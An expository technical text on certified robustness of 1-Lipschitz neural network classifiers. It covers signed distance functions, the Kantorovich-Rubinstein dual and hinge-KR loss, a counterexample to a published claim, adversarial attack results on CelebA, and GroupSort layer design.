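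*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance function d is 1-Lipschitz by considering two cases. If x and y are in the same class, a path from x to the other class can go through y, so the distance from x to the other class is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y are in different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point w. The distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − w‖, and the distance from y is at most ‖w − y‖. Since d has opposite signs at x and y, its two values differ by the sum of these distances, which is at most ‖x − w‖ + ‖w − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

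Every decision boundary therefore has a 1-Lipschitz score with an exact certificate, namely its signed distance function d. If another 1-Lipschitz score f gives the same predictions, the two-class certificate proves that the boundary is at least |f(x)| away from x. So |f(x)| ≤ |d(x)|, and wherever f and d differ, |f(x)| is less than the true distance. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) had an exact certificate because dividing its score by 5, the length of the weight vector, gives the signed distance function.

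A 1-Lipschitz score can understate the distance to the boundary. One example is the function on the number line that is zero at 0, has slope 0.2 between −1 and 1, and has slope 1 everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its score is only 0.2 at x = 1, where the distance is 1, and 2.2 at x = 3, where the distance is 3. Multiplying the score by 5 does not help, because it also raises the Lipschitz constant to 5. The shortfall comes from the shallow slope near the boundary. Brau and colleagues make the same point with gradients. The gradient of the distance function has norm exactly 1 almost everywhere, whereas the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz score can have a smaller norm.

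In ordinary networks, the looseness of the bound on L usually reduces the certified radius more than the shape of the score does. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured both effects in a network they trained without Lipschitz regularisation. Their bound on L was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, which was 1.13 times the steepest slope near the input. The perturbation an attack needed was 1.82 times the radius based on that local slope. The three factors multiply to about 82. They are estimates, since a search may miss the steepest slope and an attack may miss the smallest perturbation.

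Networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz can also have loose certificates. In CIFAR-10 tests by *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, one classifier with a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class had a CRA of 44.46%, while 72.07% of the test images withstood a gradient-based attack. Its designers aimed to resist attacks rather than to obtain certificates. The attack may also have missed adversarial perturbations, which would explain some of the difference.

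### Classifiers built around the signed distance

Classifying by signed distance predates the work on certificates. Boczko and Young (2018), in *The Signed Distance Function*, a preprint that first appeared in 2005, argued that most nonlinear classifiers in effect reconstruct an indicator function, which jumps between values at the boundary. They proposed reconstructing the signed distance function instead. On linear test problems, their method made on average 50% fewer errors than standard support vector machines.

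If a smooth score has gradient norm 1 throughout an open region containing the decision boundary, then near the boundary it equals the signed distance to it. Brau worked in 2023 on classifiers designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers. Where the property holds, the certified radius equals the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation, so a single evaluation of the network solves the attacker's optimisation problem.

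*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to problems where the classifier has examples of only one class and must recognise inputs outside it. The method creates an artificial distribution that fills the rest of image space, leaving a gap of 2ε around the real data. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to separate the two distributions, using a loss that combines the KR dual with a penalty on inputs too close to the boundary. In theory the best solution yields the signed distance function, though a trained network may not reach that solution.

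### Scale and correctness

Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the certified radius. The scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 become 210, 140 and 30, and the margin grows from 0.7 to 70. The Lipschitz constant of the score vector also grows, from 1 to 100, so the radius is still 70/(100√2) = 0.495. A program that left the constant at 1 would wrongly report a radius of 49.5, which is close to the largest possible distance between two images in the CIFAR-10 format, the 55.4 between all black and all white.

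Training also has to account for scale. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that common losses increase the margin between scores, which doesn't necessarily move the boundary away from the inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues addressed this by adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the desired radius. Scaling up the scores can't offset the added term, because the term grows with L, so the network has to increase the margin relative to L.

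A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so wrong predictions can have large radii too. An extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same scores and always predicts "cat". Its Lipschitz constant is 0, so no perturbation can change its prediction. On the CIFAR-10 test set, where a tenth of the images are cats, its CRA is 10% at every radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal for their training method if c is very large.

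Researchers evaluating a classifier on labelled images can make the margin account for correctness by subtracting the highest wrong-class score from the true-class score and setting negative results to zero. A misclassified image then gets a radius of zero. A classifier in use has no true label, so its margin has to use the predicted class instead. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at prediction time, which no current method comes close to achieving.

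### A guarantee for shifted distributions

The KR dual does lead to a guarantee of its own, which concerns the mean loss over a whole distribution instead of the prediction for one input. Fix a class, and let ℓ(x) be the loss when an input x has that label. Suppose that ℓ is K-Lipschitz. Let P be the original distribution of inputs in the class, and Q a shifted one. Dividing ℓ by K gives a 1-Lipschitz function, which is one of the candidates in the dual, so

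E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = K · (E_Q[ℓ/K] − E_P[ℓ/K]) ≤ K · W1(Q, P).

If W1 is at most ε, the mean loss rises by at most Kε. With several classes, the same bound holds for the overall mean loss if the average of the per-class W1 distances, weighted by class frequency, is at most ε.

The derivation uses only the easy half of the theorem, the inequality that holds for any 1-Lipschitz function. The other half shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. For any P and Q on a compact space, K times a Kantorovich potential is a K-Lipschitz function whose mean rises by exactly K · W1. Adding a constant makes this function non-negative, as a loss usually is.

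The labels have to stay fixed because W1 between unlabelled inputs does not depend on them. If every cat picture were relabelled "dog" and every dog picture "cat", the distribution of pictures would not change, so W1 would be zero, but a good classifier would be wrong on nearly all of them.

The share of errors is not itself a Lipschitz loss, since it jumps at the boundary, but a Lipschitz loss can bound it from above. Suppose that f is a 1-Lipschitz two-class score, and let y be 1 or −1 according to the true class. The loss

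ℓ(x) = max(0, 1 − y · f(x)/0.5)

is at least 1 for every misclassified input, so its mean is at least the error rate. Its Lipschitz constant is 2. If the classifier gets every input right with a score of at least 0.5 in absolute value, the mean loss is zero. After any shift with a W1 of at most 0.1, the mean loss is at most 2 · 0.1 = 0.2, so at most 20% of the predictions are wrong.

If each input can move by at most 0.1, the certificate for individual inputs gives a stronger result for the same classifier. No prediction changes, because all the certified radii are at least 0.5. W1 limits only the average movement, so with an average budget of 0.1, a tenth of the inputs can move a distance of 1 while the rest stay where they are. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible would instead move a fifth of the inputs just far enough to cross the boundary. If those inputs are exactly 0.5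 from the boundary, this uses the whole budget and brings the error rate to the 20% limit.

Moving every input by at most ε keeps W1 at or below ε, so the guarantee for distributions covers these attacks and many others. But it limits only the mean loss and does not identify which predictions are safe. It is also harder to apply than the certificate for one input, which needs only the scores and a bound on L. The guarantee for distributions requires knowing that the W1 distance between the old and new data is at most ε, and this distance is hard to estimate from samples of images.

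## Why the KR dual alone classifies badly, and the hinge correction

A potential of the KR dual is a 1-Lipschitz score, so its sign gives a classifier with a certificate. Among all 1-Lipschitz scores, it has the largest average certified radius, if the radii of misclassified inputs count as negative. But a potential can misclassify inputs that other 1-Lipschitz scores get right, even when a clear gap separates the classes. Serrurier and colleagues addressed this by adding an error penalty to the dual.

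### A limit on average robustness

Suppose that the two classes are equally frequent, and let y be 1 for inputs from P+ and −1 for inputs from P−. The certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz score f at x is |f(x)|. The product y · f(x) is therefore the radius if the prediction is correct and minus the radius if it is wrong. We can call it the signed radius. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, measure robustness by averaging it, on the grounds that a confident error is worse than a hesitant one. Since half of the inputs come from each class,

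E[y · f(x)] = ½ (E_P+[f] − E_P−[f]) ≤ ½ W1(P+, P−).

The inequality comes from the KR dual and is an equality for a potential. In this sense, as Béthune and colleagues point out, no 1-Lipschitz classifier is more robust than a potential.

The same limit applies to classifiers whose scores are not 1-Lipschitz. The signed distance function d of any decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, and y · d(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, negative if x is misclassified. So for every classifier that uses both labels, the mean of y · d(x) is at most W1/2.

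Suppose the cheapest transport plan connects an input x from P+ to an input z from P−. Because d is 1-Lipschitz, their signed distances to the boundary, counted as positive on the correct side, add up to at most the distance between x and z. Averaged over all connected pairs, this sum is at most W1, so the average signed distance per input is at most W1/2. If W1 is small, no classifier can be accurate and also keep its boundary far from the inputs on average.

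### Errors that a potential cannot avoid

In the four-point example, P+ has mass 0.1 at 1 and 0.9 at 10, P− has mass 0.5 at each of 0 and 2, and W1 is 8.1, so the mean signed radius is at most 4.05. Between 0 and 10, every potential equals x plus a constant, so it ranks the points in the order 0, 1, 2, 10. The classes alternate in this order, so no threshold separates them, although points of different classes are always at least 1 apart. The best threshold lies between 2 and 10 and misclassifies the point 1, which accounts for 5% of all inputs. Placing the threshold at 2.5 gives the score x − 2.5.

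A different 1-Lipschitz score, g, classifies all four points correctly. It takes the values −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 7.5 at 0, 1, 2 and 10.

| Point | Class | Share of inputs | Signed radius with x − 2.5 | Signed radius with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | positive | 5% | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | negative | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | positive | 45% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Mean | | | 4.05 | 3.65 |

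Compared with g, the potential gains 2 units of radius at the point 0 and loses 2 at the point 1. Since the point 0 has five times as many inputs, the average goes up, and the potential scores higher on the KR dual despite its errors. The KR dual averages over inputs, so large radii at some inputs can outweigh mistakes at others.

The potential still has a higher CRA than g at some radii. At a radius of 0.4, its CRA is 95% and that of g is 100%, but at a radius of 1 the potential certifies the points 0 and 10, for a CRA of 70%, while g certifies only 10, for 45%. No classifier can correctly certify all three of the points 0, 1 and 2 at a radius above 0.5, because neighbouring points have different labels. But the dual does not suit someone who wants every input classified correctly, with whatever radius the gaps allow.

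Béthune and colleagues prove that the classification error can come arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. Their example puts positive points at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and negative points at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The optimal transport plan moves each positive point's mass 3 units to the right. An optimal potential must fall by 3 over each of these stretches and can rise by at most 1 before the next, so it falls overall along the line. Any threshold then splits the line roughly into a left part labelled positive and a right part labelled negative. Each part contains about equal numbers of both classes, so about half of the predictions are wrong.

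Serrurier and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on the KR dual alone to classify the "two moons", a standard test set of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane that a curved line separates easily. They placed the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two classes. The scores of the two classes overlapped, and the resulting boundary was better than guessing but clearly not the best one.

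### The hinge-KR loss

Their remedy, the hinge-KR (hKR) loss, has two terms:

L(f) = E_P−[f] − E_P+[f] + λ · E[max(0, m − y · f(x))],

where m > 0 is the required margin and λ ≥ 0 is the weight of the hinge term. The network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, and training minimises L. The difference between the two means is the KR dual with its sign reversed, so minimising it pushes the scores of the classes apart. The hinge term is zero for inputs that the network classifies correctly with a score of at least m in absolute value. For all other inputs it grows in proportion to the shortfall. It also fixes the constant that the dual leaves open, so that zero becomes a sensible threshold.

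Each term supplies something the other lacks. With the hinge term alone and m = 0.5, scores of 0.5 and 7.5 at the point 10 give the same loss, although the second score gives a certified radius fifteen times as large. The KR term favours larger scores even beyond the margin. Increasing m instead does not avoid the conflict between accuracy and average radius. As Serrurier and colleagues note, if m is so large that every input's score falls short of it, and the classes are equally frequent, the hinge term becomes a constant minus half the difference in means. Minimising it is then the same as maximising the KR dual.

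With m = 0.5, the hinge term of x − 2.5 is zero at every point except 1, where the shortfall is 2. Averaged over all inputs, this comes to 0.05 · 2 = 0.1. The hinge term of g is zero everywhere, and its means differ by 7.3. The quantity to maximise, −L, is therefore

- 8.1 − 0.1λ for x − 2.5,
- 7.3 for g.

The two scores do equally well at λ = 8; x − 2.5 is better for smaller λ and g for larger λ. The transport problem below confirms that no other 1-Lipschitz score beats the better of the two.

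On the two moons, Serrurier and colleagues found that the hKR loss removed the overlap between the scores and gave a nearly optimal boundary. *Example 2*, a short program published by the DEEL research project, repeats the experiment with 5,000 points and m = 0.29. The network classified 63% of the points correctly in the first pass through the training data and made no errors by the fourth. Accuracy then stayed above 99.9% through the tenth pass, while the difference in means grew from 0.52 to 0.79. The hinge term was close to zero by then, so the KR term was still enlarging the certified radii after the errors had almost disappeared.

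For more than two classes, the method trains one 1-Lipschitz score per class to separate that class from all the others, and adds up the losses. This version can classify poorly. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) reports that it reached 72.2% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Modifying the loss to give more weight to the wrong classes with the highest scores raised accuracy to 88.6%, about the same as an ordinary network's, but made the classifier somewhat less robust.

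### The transport problem behind the loss

Serrurier and colleagues prove that adding the hinge term to the KR dual still gives the dual of a transport problem, but one in which a plan may move the mass at a point more than once.

Suppose again that the classes are equally frequent. A positive input with score s contributes s − (λ/2) · max(0, m − s) to −L. This is the smallest value of

a · s − (a − 1) · m, for a between 1 and 1 + λ/2.

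If s is at least m, the smallest value occurs at a = 1, and otherwise it occurs at a = 1 + λ/2. Negative inputs work the same way with −s in place of s. We can interpret a as the number of times that a plan moves the mass at the input. Let π be any plan that moves the mass at each point at least once and at most 1 + λ/2 times, and let M be the total mass it moves. Then for every 1-Lipschitz f,

−L(f) ≤ (the sum over π of f(x) − f(z)) − 2m(M − 1) ≤ (the transport cost of π) − 2m(M − 1).

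The second inequality is the Lipschitz condition, applied to each connected pair as in the proof of the KR dual. The theorem adds that the best score and the best plan give the same value. (The published theorem has a plus sign before the mass terms. A later proof in the appendix to Serrurier and colleagues has a minus sign, which agrees with the derivation here.)

The plans for the four-point example explain the switch at λ = 8. With m = 0.5, we minimise the transport cost minus (M − 1).

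| λ | Mass from 1 to 0 | Mass from 10 to 0 | Mass from 10 to 2 | M | Transport cost | Cost − (M − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

As λ grows, the plan can use the small mass at 1 several times to supply its neighbour at 0, so less mass has to travel from 10. At λ = 8 it can use this mass five times, which is enough to supply the point 0 completely, so the last column equals 8.1 − 0.1λ up to λ = 8 and stays at 7.3 beyond it. The scores x − 2.5 and g attain these values, so each is optimal in its range.

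Serrurier and colleagues likewise say that, in general, the relaxed problem gives more weight to close pairs of inputs from different classes, which are the hardest to classify.

They also prove that an optimal score exists for every λ > 0. The hinge term penalizes adding a large constant to a score, because this gives one whole class the wrong sign. We can therefore restrict the search to 1-Lipschitz functions whose absolute value stays below a fixed bound. On a compact space, a continuous objective always attains its best value on such a set.

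The slope result for potentials also holds for optimal scores. If f and π are both optimal, the two inequalities above are equalities, so f(x) − f(z) equals the distance between x and z for almost every connected pair. f then falls at a rate of exactly 1 along the line from x to z. Serrurier and colleagues conclude that if the optimal plan has a density, some optimal score has gradient norm 1 with probability 1. A finite training set does not meet that condition, although the slope along the connecting lines is still 1. This result is one reason to build the network from layers that do not shrink gradients.

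### The claim of perfect classification

Serrurier and colleagues make their strongest claim in Proposition 2, which concerns equally frequent classes where inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. They state that, if the score is rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz, every optimal score for the hKR loss with margin ε has a hinge term of zero and therefore classifies every input correctly. The published statement covers every λ ≥ 0.

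It cannot hold for λ = 0, where the loss is just the KR dual. In the four-point example, adding 1,000 to a potential gives another optimal score, which labels all four points positive.

The same example shows that the proposition also fails for some positive weights. (This counterexample is this reference's own calculation.) With ε = 0.4, the condition holds because inputs from different classes are at least 1 apart, which is more than 0.8. The calculation for margin 0.5 also works for margin 0.4, and the switch again comes at λ = 8. For any smaller positive weight, the optimal score on the four points is x − 2.4, which misclassifies the point 1. In the proposition, λ multiplies the sum of the two class averages rather than the average over all inputs, so the switch comes at λ = 4 in that notation.

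The proof in Serrurier and colleagues goes wrong where it replaces the relaxed plans with ordinary ones. Every connected pair is more than 2ε apart, so each additional unit of mass adds a distance greater than the 2ε subtracted for it. The proof therefore takes the best plan to be one that moves no additional mass. But moving more mass on one route can let other mass travel a shorter distance. In this example, moving an additional unit from 1 to 0 adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the total, but it also allows a unit from 10 to go to 2 instead of 0, which reduces the total by 2. The step therefore fails here for every λ > 0, including weights above the switch, where the conclusion happens to be true.

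A weaker claim does hold for a finite set of inputs with large enough gaps between the classes. Finding the best score is then a linear programme, and a sufficiently large λ forces the hinge term to zero. The λ required depends on the data, and rare inputs can make it very large. In the four-point example, the switch would come at λ = 98 if the mass at 1 were 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the remaining 0.99 at 10. Serrurier and colleagues used a weight of 50 in their image experiments. None of this affects the certificate, which relies only on the Lipschitz bound.

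### Tests under attack

Serrurier and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits (MNIST), on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The CelebA task was to decide whether a person wears eyeglasses. Its training and test sets each had 16,914 images of 128 by 128 pixels, and 38% of the people wore glasses.

The hKR network had a margin of 1 and a hinge weight of 50. One comparison network used adversarial training, on images that an attack had already altered. Two others were also 1-Lipschitz, one trained with the hinge term alone and the other with the logarithmic loss common in classification. All the networks had the same layers apart from the weight normalisation and the operations between layers.

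The researchers attacked 500 test images in three ways. The l2 version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and stays within the permitted distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on CelebA.

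| Attack | l2 norm | hKR | Hinge only | Logarithmic loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.07 | 97.2 | 94.51 | 98.04 |
| FGSM | 2 | 87.44 | 86.79 | 81.40 | 90.52 |
| FGSM | 5 | 64.01 | 37.70 | 43.90 | 82.96 |
| PGD | 2 | 88.75 | 88.65 | 84.17 | 81.98 |
| PGD | 5 | 69.79 | 34.90 | 48.02 | 61.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 88.62 | 80.80 | 79.02 | 32.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 56.44 | 29.46 | 32.81 | 13.17 |

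If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation of l2 norm 5 spread evenly over such an image changes each value by nearly six grey levels. At this norm, adversarial training does best under FGSM, with 82.96% against 64.01% for the hKR network, but worst under Carlini-Wagner, with 13.17% against 56.44%. An attacker can choose the method, so each network's lowest figure is the most informative, and the hKR network's lowest figure is the highest at both norms. Its clean accuracy is about two percentage points below that of adversarial training.

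These figures are all empirical, and some of them suggest that PGD was weak here. PGD takes many steps, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM, which takes only one. But at norm 5 the hKR network got 69.79% right under PGD and only 64.01% under FGSM. The three 1-Lipschitz networks show the same reversal in five of their six comparisons. PGD may have used too few steps or steps of the wrong size, which would make these networks look more robust than they are.

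With 500 images, sampling error alone is about ±4 percentage points for a figure near 56%, but the hKR network's lead at norm 5 is far larger. The percentages are not multiples of 0.2, so they cannot be plain shares of 500 images. The researchers also ran DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations, on 2,000 images per dataset. The hKR network was again among the most robust. On CelebA, the hinge-only and adversarially trained networks started with higher accuracy but lost it under large perturbations.

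The comparison with the hinge-only network does not isolate the benefit of the KR term. Both networks used a margin of 1 on CelebA, and the hinge term does not reward scores beyond that margin. A perturbation of norm 5 is much larger than the hinge-only network was trained to resist, and a larger margin might have closed part of the gap. Béthune and colleagues stress that the parameters of a loss largely determine how a 1-Lipschitz network trades accuracy for robustness.

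The networks were also not strictly 1-Lipschitz. Serrurier and colleagues divided the weights of their convolutional layers by an estimated factor that, as they acknowledge, is not a strict upper bound, so each network's score only approximates a certified radius.

### Attacks as transport paths

The theory also predicts what an attack on an hKR network should look like. Suppose that f is an optimal score, that x is a correctly classified positive input, and that the optimal plan connects it to a correctly classified negative input z. Between x and z, the score falls at a rate of exactly 1. It therefore reaches zero at a distance f(x) from x, at the point

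x − f(x) · ∇f(x).

The certificate rules out any boundary point at a distance less than f(x) from x, so this point is a nearest one. The certified radius is therefore exact, and the shortest attack follows the line along which the plan moves x towards the other class. Serrurier and colleagues prove a version of this result in a 2022 paper and interpret the altered image as an explanation of the prediction, since it shows what would have to change for the classifier to choose the other class.

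The argument holds only if x and z are both on the correct side of the boundary. The 2022 proof derives this from the earlier claim that the optimal score makes no errors when the classes are separate, but that claim is false for small λ. In the four-point example with m = 0.5 and λ below 8, the plan moves all the mass at 1 to 0, while the boundary is at 2.5. The misclassified point 1 therefore moves away from the boundary along its transport path. The result still holds for correctly classified pairs, but it describes an optimal score, which a trained network only approximates.

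The results on images partly fit the prediction. In the 2021 experiments, Serrurier and colleagues observed that the hKR network's accuracy depended little on the attack, as one would expect if all attacks found the same direction. The three figures in the table are within 1.3 percentage points of one another at norm 2, but they range from 56.44% to 69.79% at norm 5. The perturbation that changed the prediction was barely visible for the adversarially trained network, but for the hKR network it added marks around the eyes and the top of the nose of people without glasses, and tended to erase the frames of people who wore them. Moving each image along the gradient by twice its score, without running any attack, produced similar changes.

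These pictures do not prove that the gradient follows the optimal plan. If the plan matched a face to a particular photograph in the training set, the path between them would change the hair and background as well as the eyes. Changes concentrated around the glasses fit better with the unknown plan between the full populations of faces, in which a face may have a nearly identical counterpart with glasses.

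In the 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues trained hKR networks and ordinary networks of similar design on FashionMNIST, 22 labels of CelebA, pictures of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They then examined saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and so mark the pixels that most influence the score. In one test, they replaced groups of pixels with random values and measured how well the map predicted the resulting drop in the score. The correlation on ImageNet was 0.240 for the hKR network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On the "moustache" label of CelebA it was 0.244 against 0.052, but on cats and dogs the difference was small, 0.091 against 0.080. The hKR networks' maps also changed less between similar images.

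Another test compared networks' saliency maps with ClickMe, a dataset of the image regions that people consider important for recognising objects. The hKR networks' maps matched these regions better than the maps of all the other networks, more than 100 in total, including one trained specifically to agree with people.

None of these measures compares the gradient with a transport plan. They also do not separate the effect of the KR term from that of the Lipschitz constraint, because the ordinary networks had neither. The constraint may account for much of the improvement, since Serrurier and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1-Lipschitz networks trained without this loss also gave better explanations. Testing the transport interpretation would require comparing 1-Lipschitz networks that differ only in their loss.

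The altered images were less convincing on ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of defining a transport plan for every pair of its 1,000 classes. The hKR network classified 67% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary network. On CelebA's eyeglasses label, the hKR network in the 2022 paper recognised 80% of the people with glasses and 89% of those without, compared with 96% and nearly 100% for the ordinary network.

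## Building 1-Lipschitz networks that do not flatten the function

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Researchers therefore make a network 1-Lipschitz by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. The resulting certificate is always valid, but the network's score may change so slowly that the certified radii are tiny. Much of the research on these networks has gone into designing layers that avoid this problem.

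### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose that a layer f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the next layer g has constant L_g. Applying the Lipschitz condition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖,

and repeating the step covers any number of layers. A linear layer computes Wx + b for a weight matrix W. In the l2 norm its constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest singular value. (A matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes.) Between the linear layers come activations, simple nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which has a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, a constant of 1, although the exact value is 1/4. That error alone inflates the product fourfold for every layer with a sigmoid.

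The product can be far too large even when every factor is exact. For example, a network with ten layers of norm 2 has a bound of 2^10 = 1,024. If its input has two coordinates, the odd layers could double the first and halve the second, while the even layers do the opposite. Each consecutive pair of layers would cancel out, even with ReLUs in between, because multiplying a number by 2 or 0.5 does not change its sign. The true constant would be 1, so a certificate based on the product would be 1,024 times too small. In real networks, the direction that one layer stretches most is also rarely the one that the next stretches most, which helps to explain the factor of about 40 that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

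Calculating the exact constant instead is impractical. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found one. A small construction shows why. Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(v_1 · x) + … + ReLU(v_n · x).

At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors v_i whose terms are positive. If the vectors are linearly independent, then for every subset there is an input at which only that subset's terms are positive. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum of any subset, and 100 vectors have about 10^30 subsets.

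Finding the best subset includes the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups, which is NP-hard. To see this, give each point of the graph a vector v_i with one coordinate per edge. The coordinate is 1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other end, and 0 for all other points. When we add up the vectors of one group, an edge inside the group cancels, while an edge that leaves the group contributes 1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is the number of edges between the groups. (A tiny extra coordinate for each vector makes the vectors independent without spoiling the result.)

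Designers avoid this calculation by choosing layers whose constants they know in advance.

### When a 1-Lipschitz network is too flat

If we divide each of the ten matrices in the example by 2, every layer becomes 1-Lipschitz and the bound falls to 1. But the true Lipschitz constant falls to 1/1,024, so the function is nearly flat. The scores shrink by the same factor as the bound, so no certified radius improves.

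A 1-Lipschitz network flattens its function when its layers shorten the gradient. Backpropagation computes this gradient by starting from the output and multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn. No 1-Lipschitz layer can lengthen the gradient, so if one layer shortens it, no other layer can restore the lost length. Optimal scores for the KR dual and the hKR loss have a slope of 1 along the lines of transport, and a network can reach this slope only if none of its layers shortens the gradient there. Layers that keep the gradient's length have the property that Anil and colleagues call gradient norm preservation.

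ReLU does not preserve the gradient norm, because its slope is zero for negative inputs. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which a network can compute with first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1). Both weight vectors have norm √2, so scaling each to norm 1 halves the function to |x|/2. With only one hidden layer, no other weights within this limit can produce |x|. If w_i are the weights into the hidden units and a_i the weights out of them, the slope far to the right minus the slope far to the left is the sum of a_i · |w_i|. This sum is at most 1 when both weight vectors have norm at most 1, but |x| requires it to be 2.

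Adding layers does not remove the obstacle. Anil and colleagues consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each value separately. They prove that if the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The proof starts at the last layer. Let its weights be w_i, and let s_i, between 0 and 1, be the slope of the activation that feeds weight i. The gradient keeps its full length only if multiplying each w_i by s_i does not shorten the vector of weights, which requires

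Σ (1 − s_i²) · w_i² = 0.

So every unit with a non-zero weight has slope 1 almost everywhere. Its activation only adds a constant, so the last two linear layers merge into one. Repeating the argument for the earlier layers reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

The theorem rules out exact representation. Anil and colleagues also cite a 2018 proof by Huster and colleagues that ReLU networks whose weights are constrained in the l-infinity norm cannot even approximate |x|.

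The conflict also appears in real tasks, which do not need a slope of exactly 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a total Lipschitz constant of 10. The steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was about 8, while a network with a different activation came much closer to 10. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no ReLU units were positive on more than 40% of the images. With the tightest constraint, about 10% of the units were positive on every image, so they added no nonlinearity.

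### Sorting instead of cutting off

The GroupSort activation divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and replaces each pair with its larger and smaller values. Sorting only rearranges values, so its derivative is a permutation matrix almost everywhere and preserves the length of a gradient. The theorem about linear functions does not apply because sorting compares values with one another instead of acting on each one separately.

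Three steps now produce |x| with every norm equal to 1:

- the first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2);
- sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2);
- the last layer multiplies by the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) and adds, which gives |x|.

The absolute value works equally well as the activation. Sorting a pair of values gives the same result as rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one of the rotated values and rotating back. Taking an absolute value folds space along a plane, like folding a sheet of paper, which changes no lengths within the sheet.

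Sorting in pairs is in principle as expressive as sorting in large groups, since enough layers of pairwise sorting can sort a whole list. But in the tests with a known W1 of 1, three layers were enough for whole-layer sorting, while MaxMin networks, which sort in pairs, reached only 0.72 to 0.95 and did better with seven layers than with three. Even so, Anil and colleagues found that whole-layer sorting was often harder to train.

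### Which functions these networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can come as close as desired to any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. Their proof rests on a version of the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. A set of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all others if it meets two conditions:

- for any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the set takes those values there;
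- if two functions are in the set, so are their pointwise maximum and minimum.

A single linear layer satisfies the first condition. We can satisfy the second by placing two networks side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping the larger or the smaller one.

The theorem assumes different weight limits from those used in most practical networks. For l2 distances between inputs, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. Placing networks side by side respects these limits but can violate a limit on the spectral norm. For example, a layer that maps x to x has spectral norm 1, but two such layers side by side map x to (x, x), and the combined layer has spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norm limits can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, although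 they found no function on which these networks failed. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the extension to spectral norm limits as "not immediate".

Tanielian and colleagues show that GroupSort networks can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, and they bound the size needed. On the number line, a function with m pieces needs at most 3m² + m − 1 units, or 199 for eight pieces. For an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function on a d-dimensional cube and an error of ε, their bound on the size is proportional to (2√d/ε)^(d²). With an error of 0.1, this expression is 640,000 in two dimensions and has about 29 million digits in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Because the bound covers the worst possible function, it does not predict the size that a classifier of photographs needs, but it also does not guarantee that a network of practical size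 is large enough.

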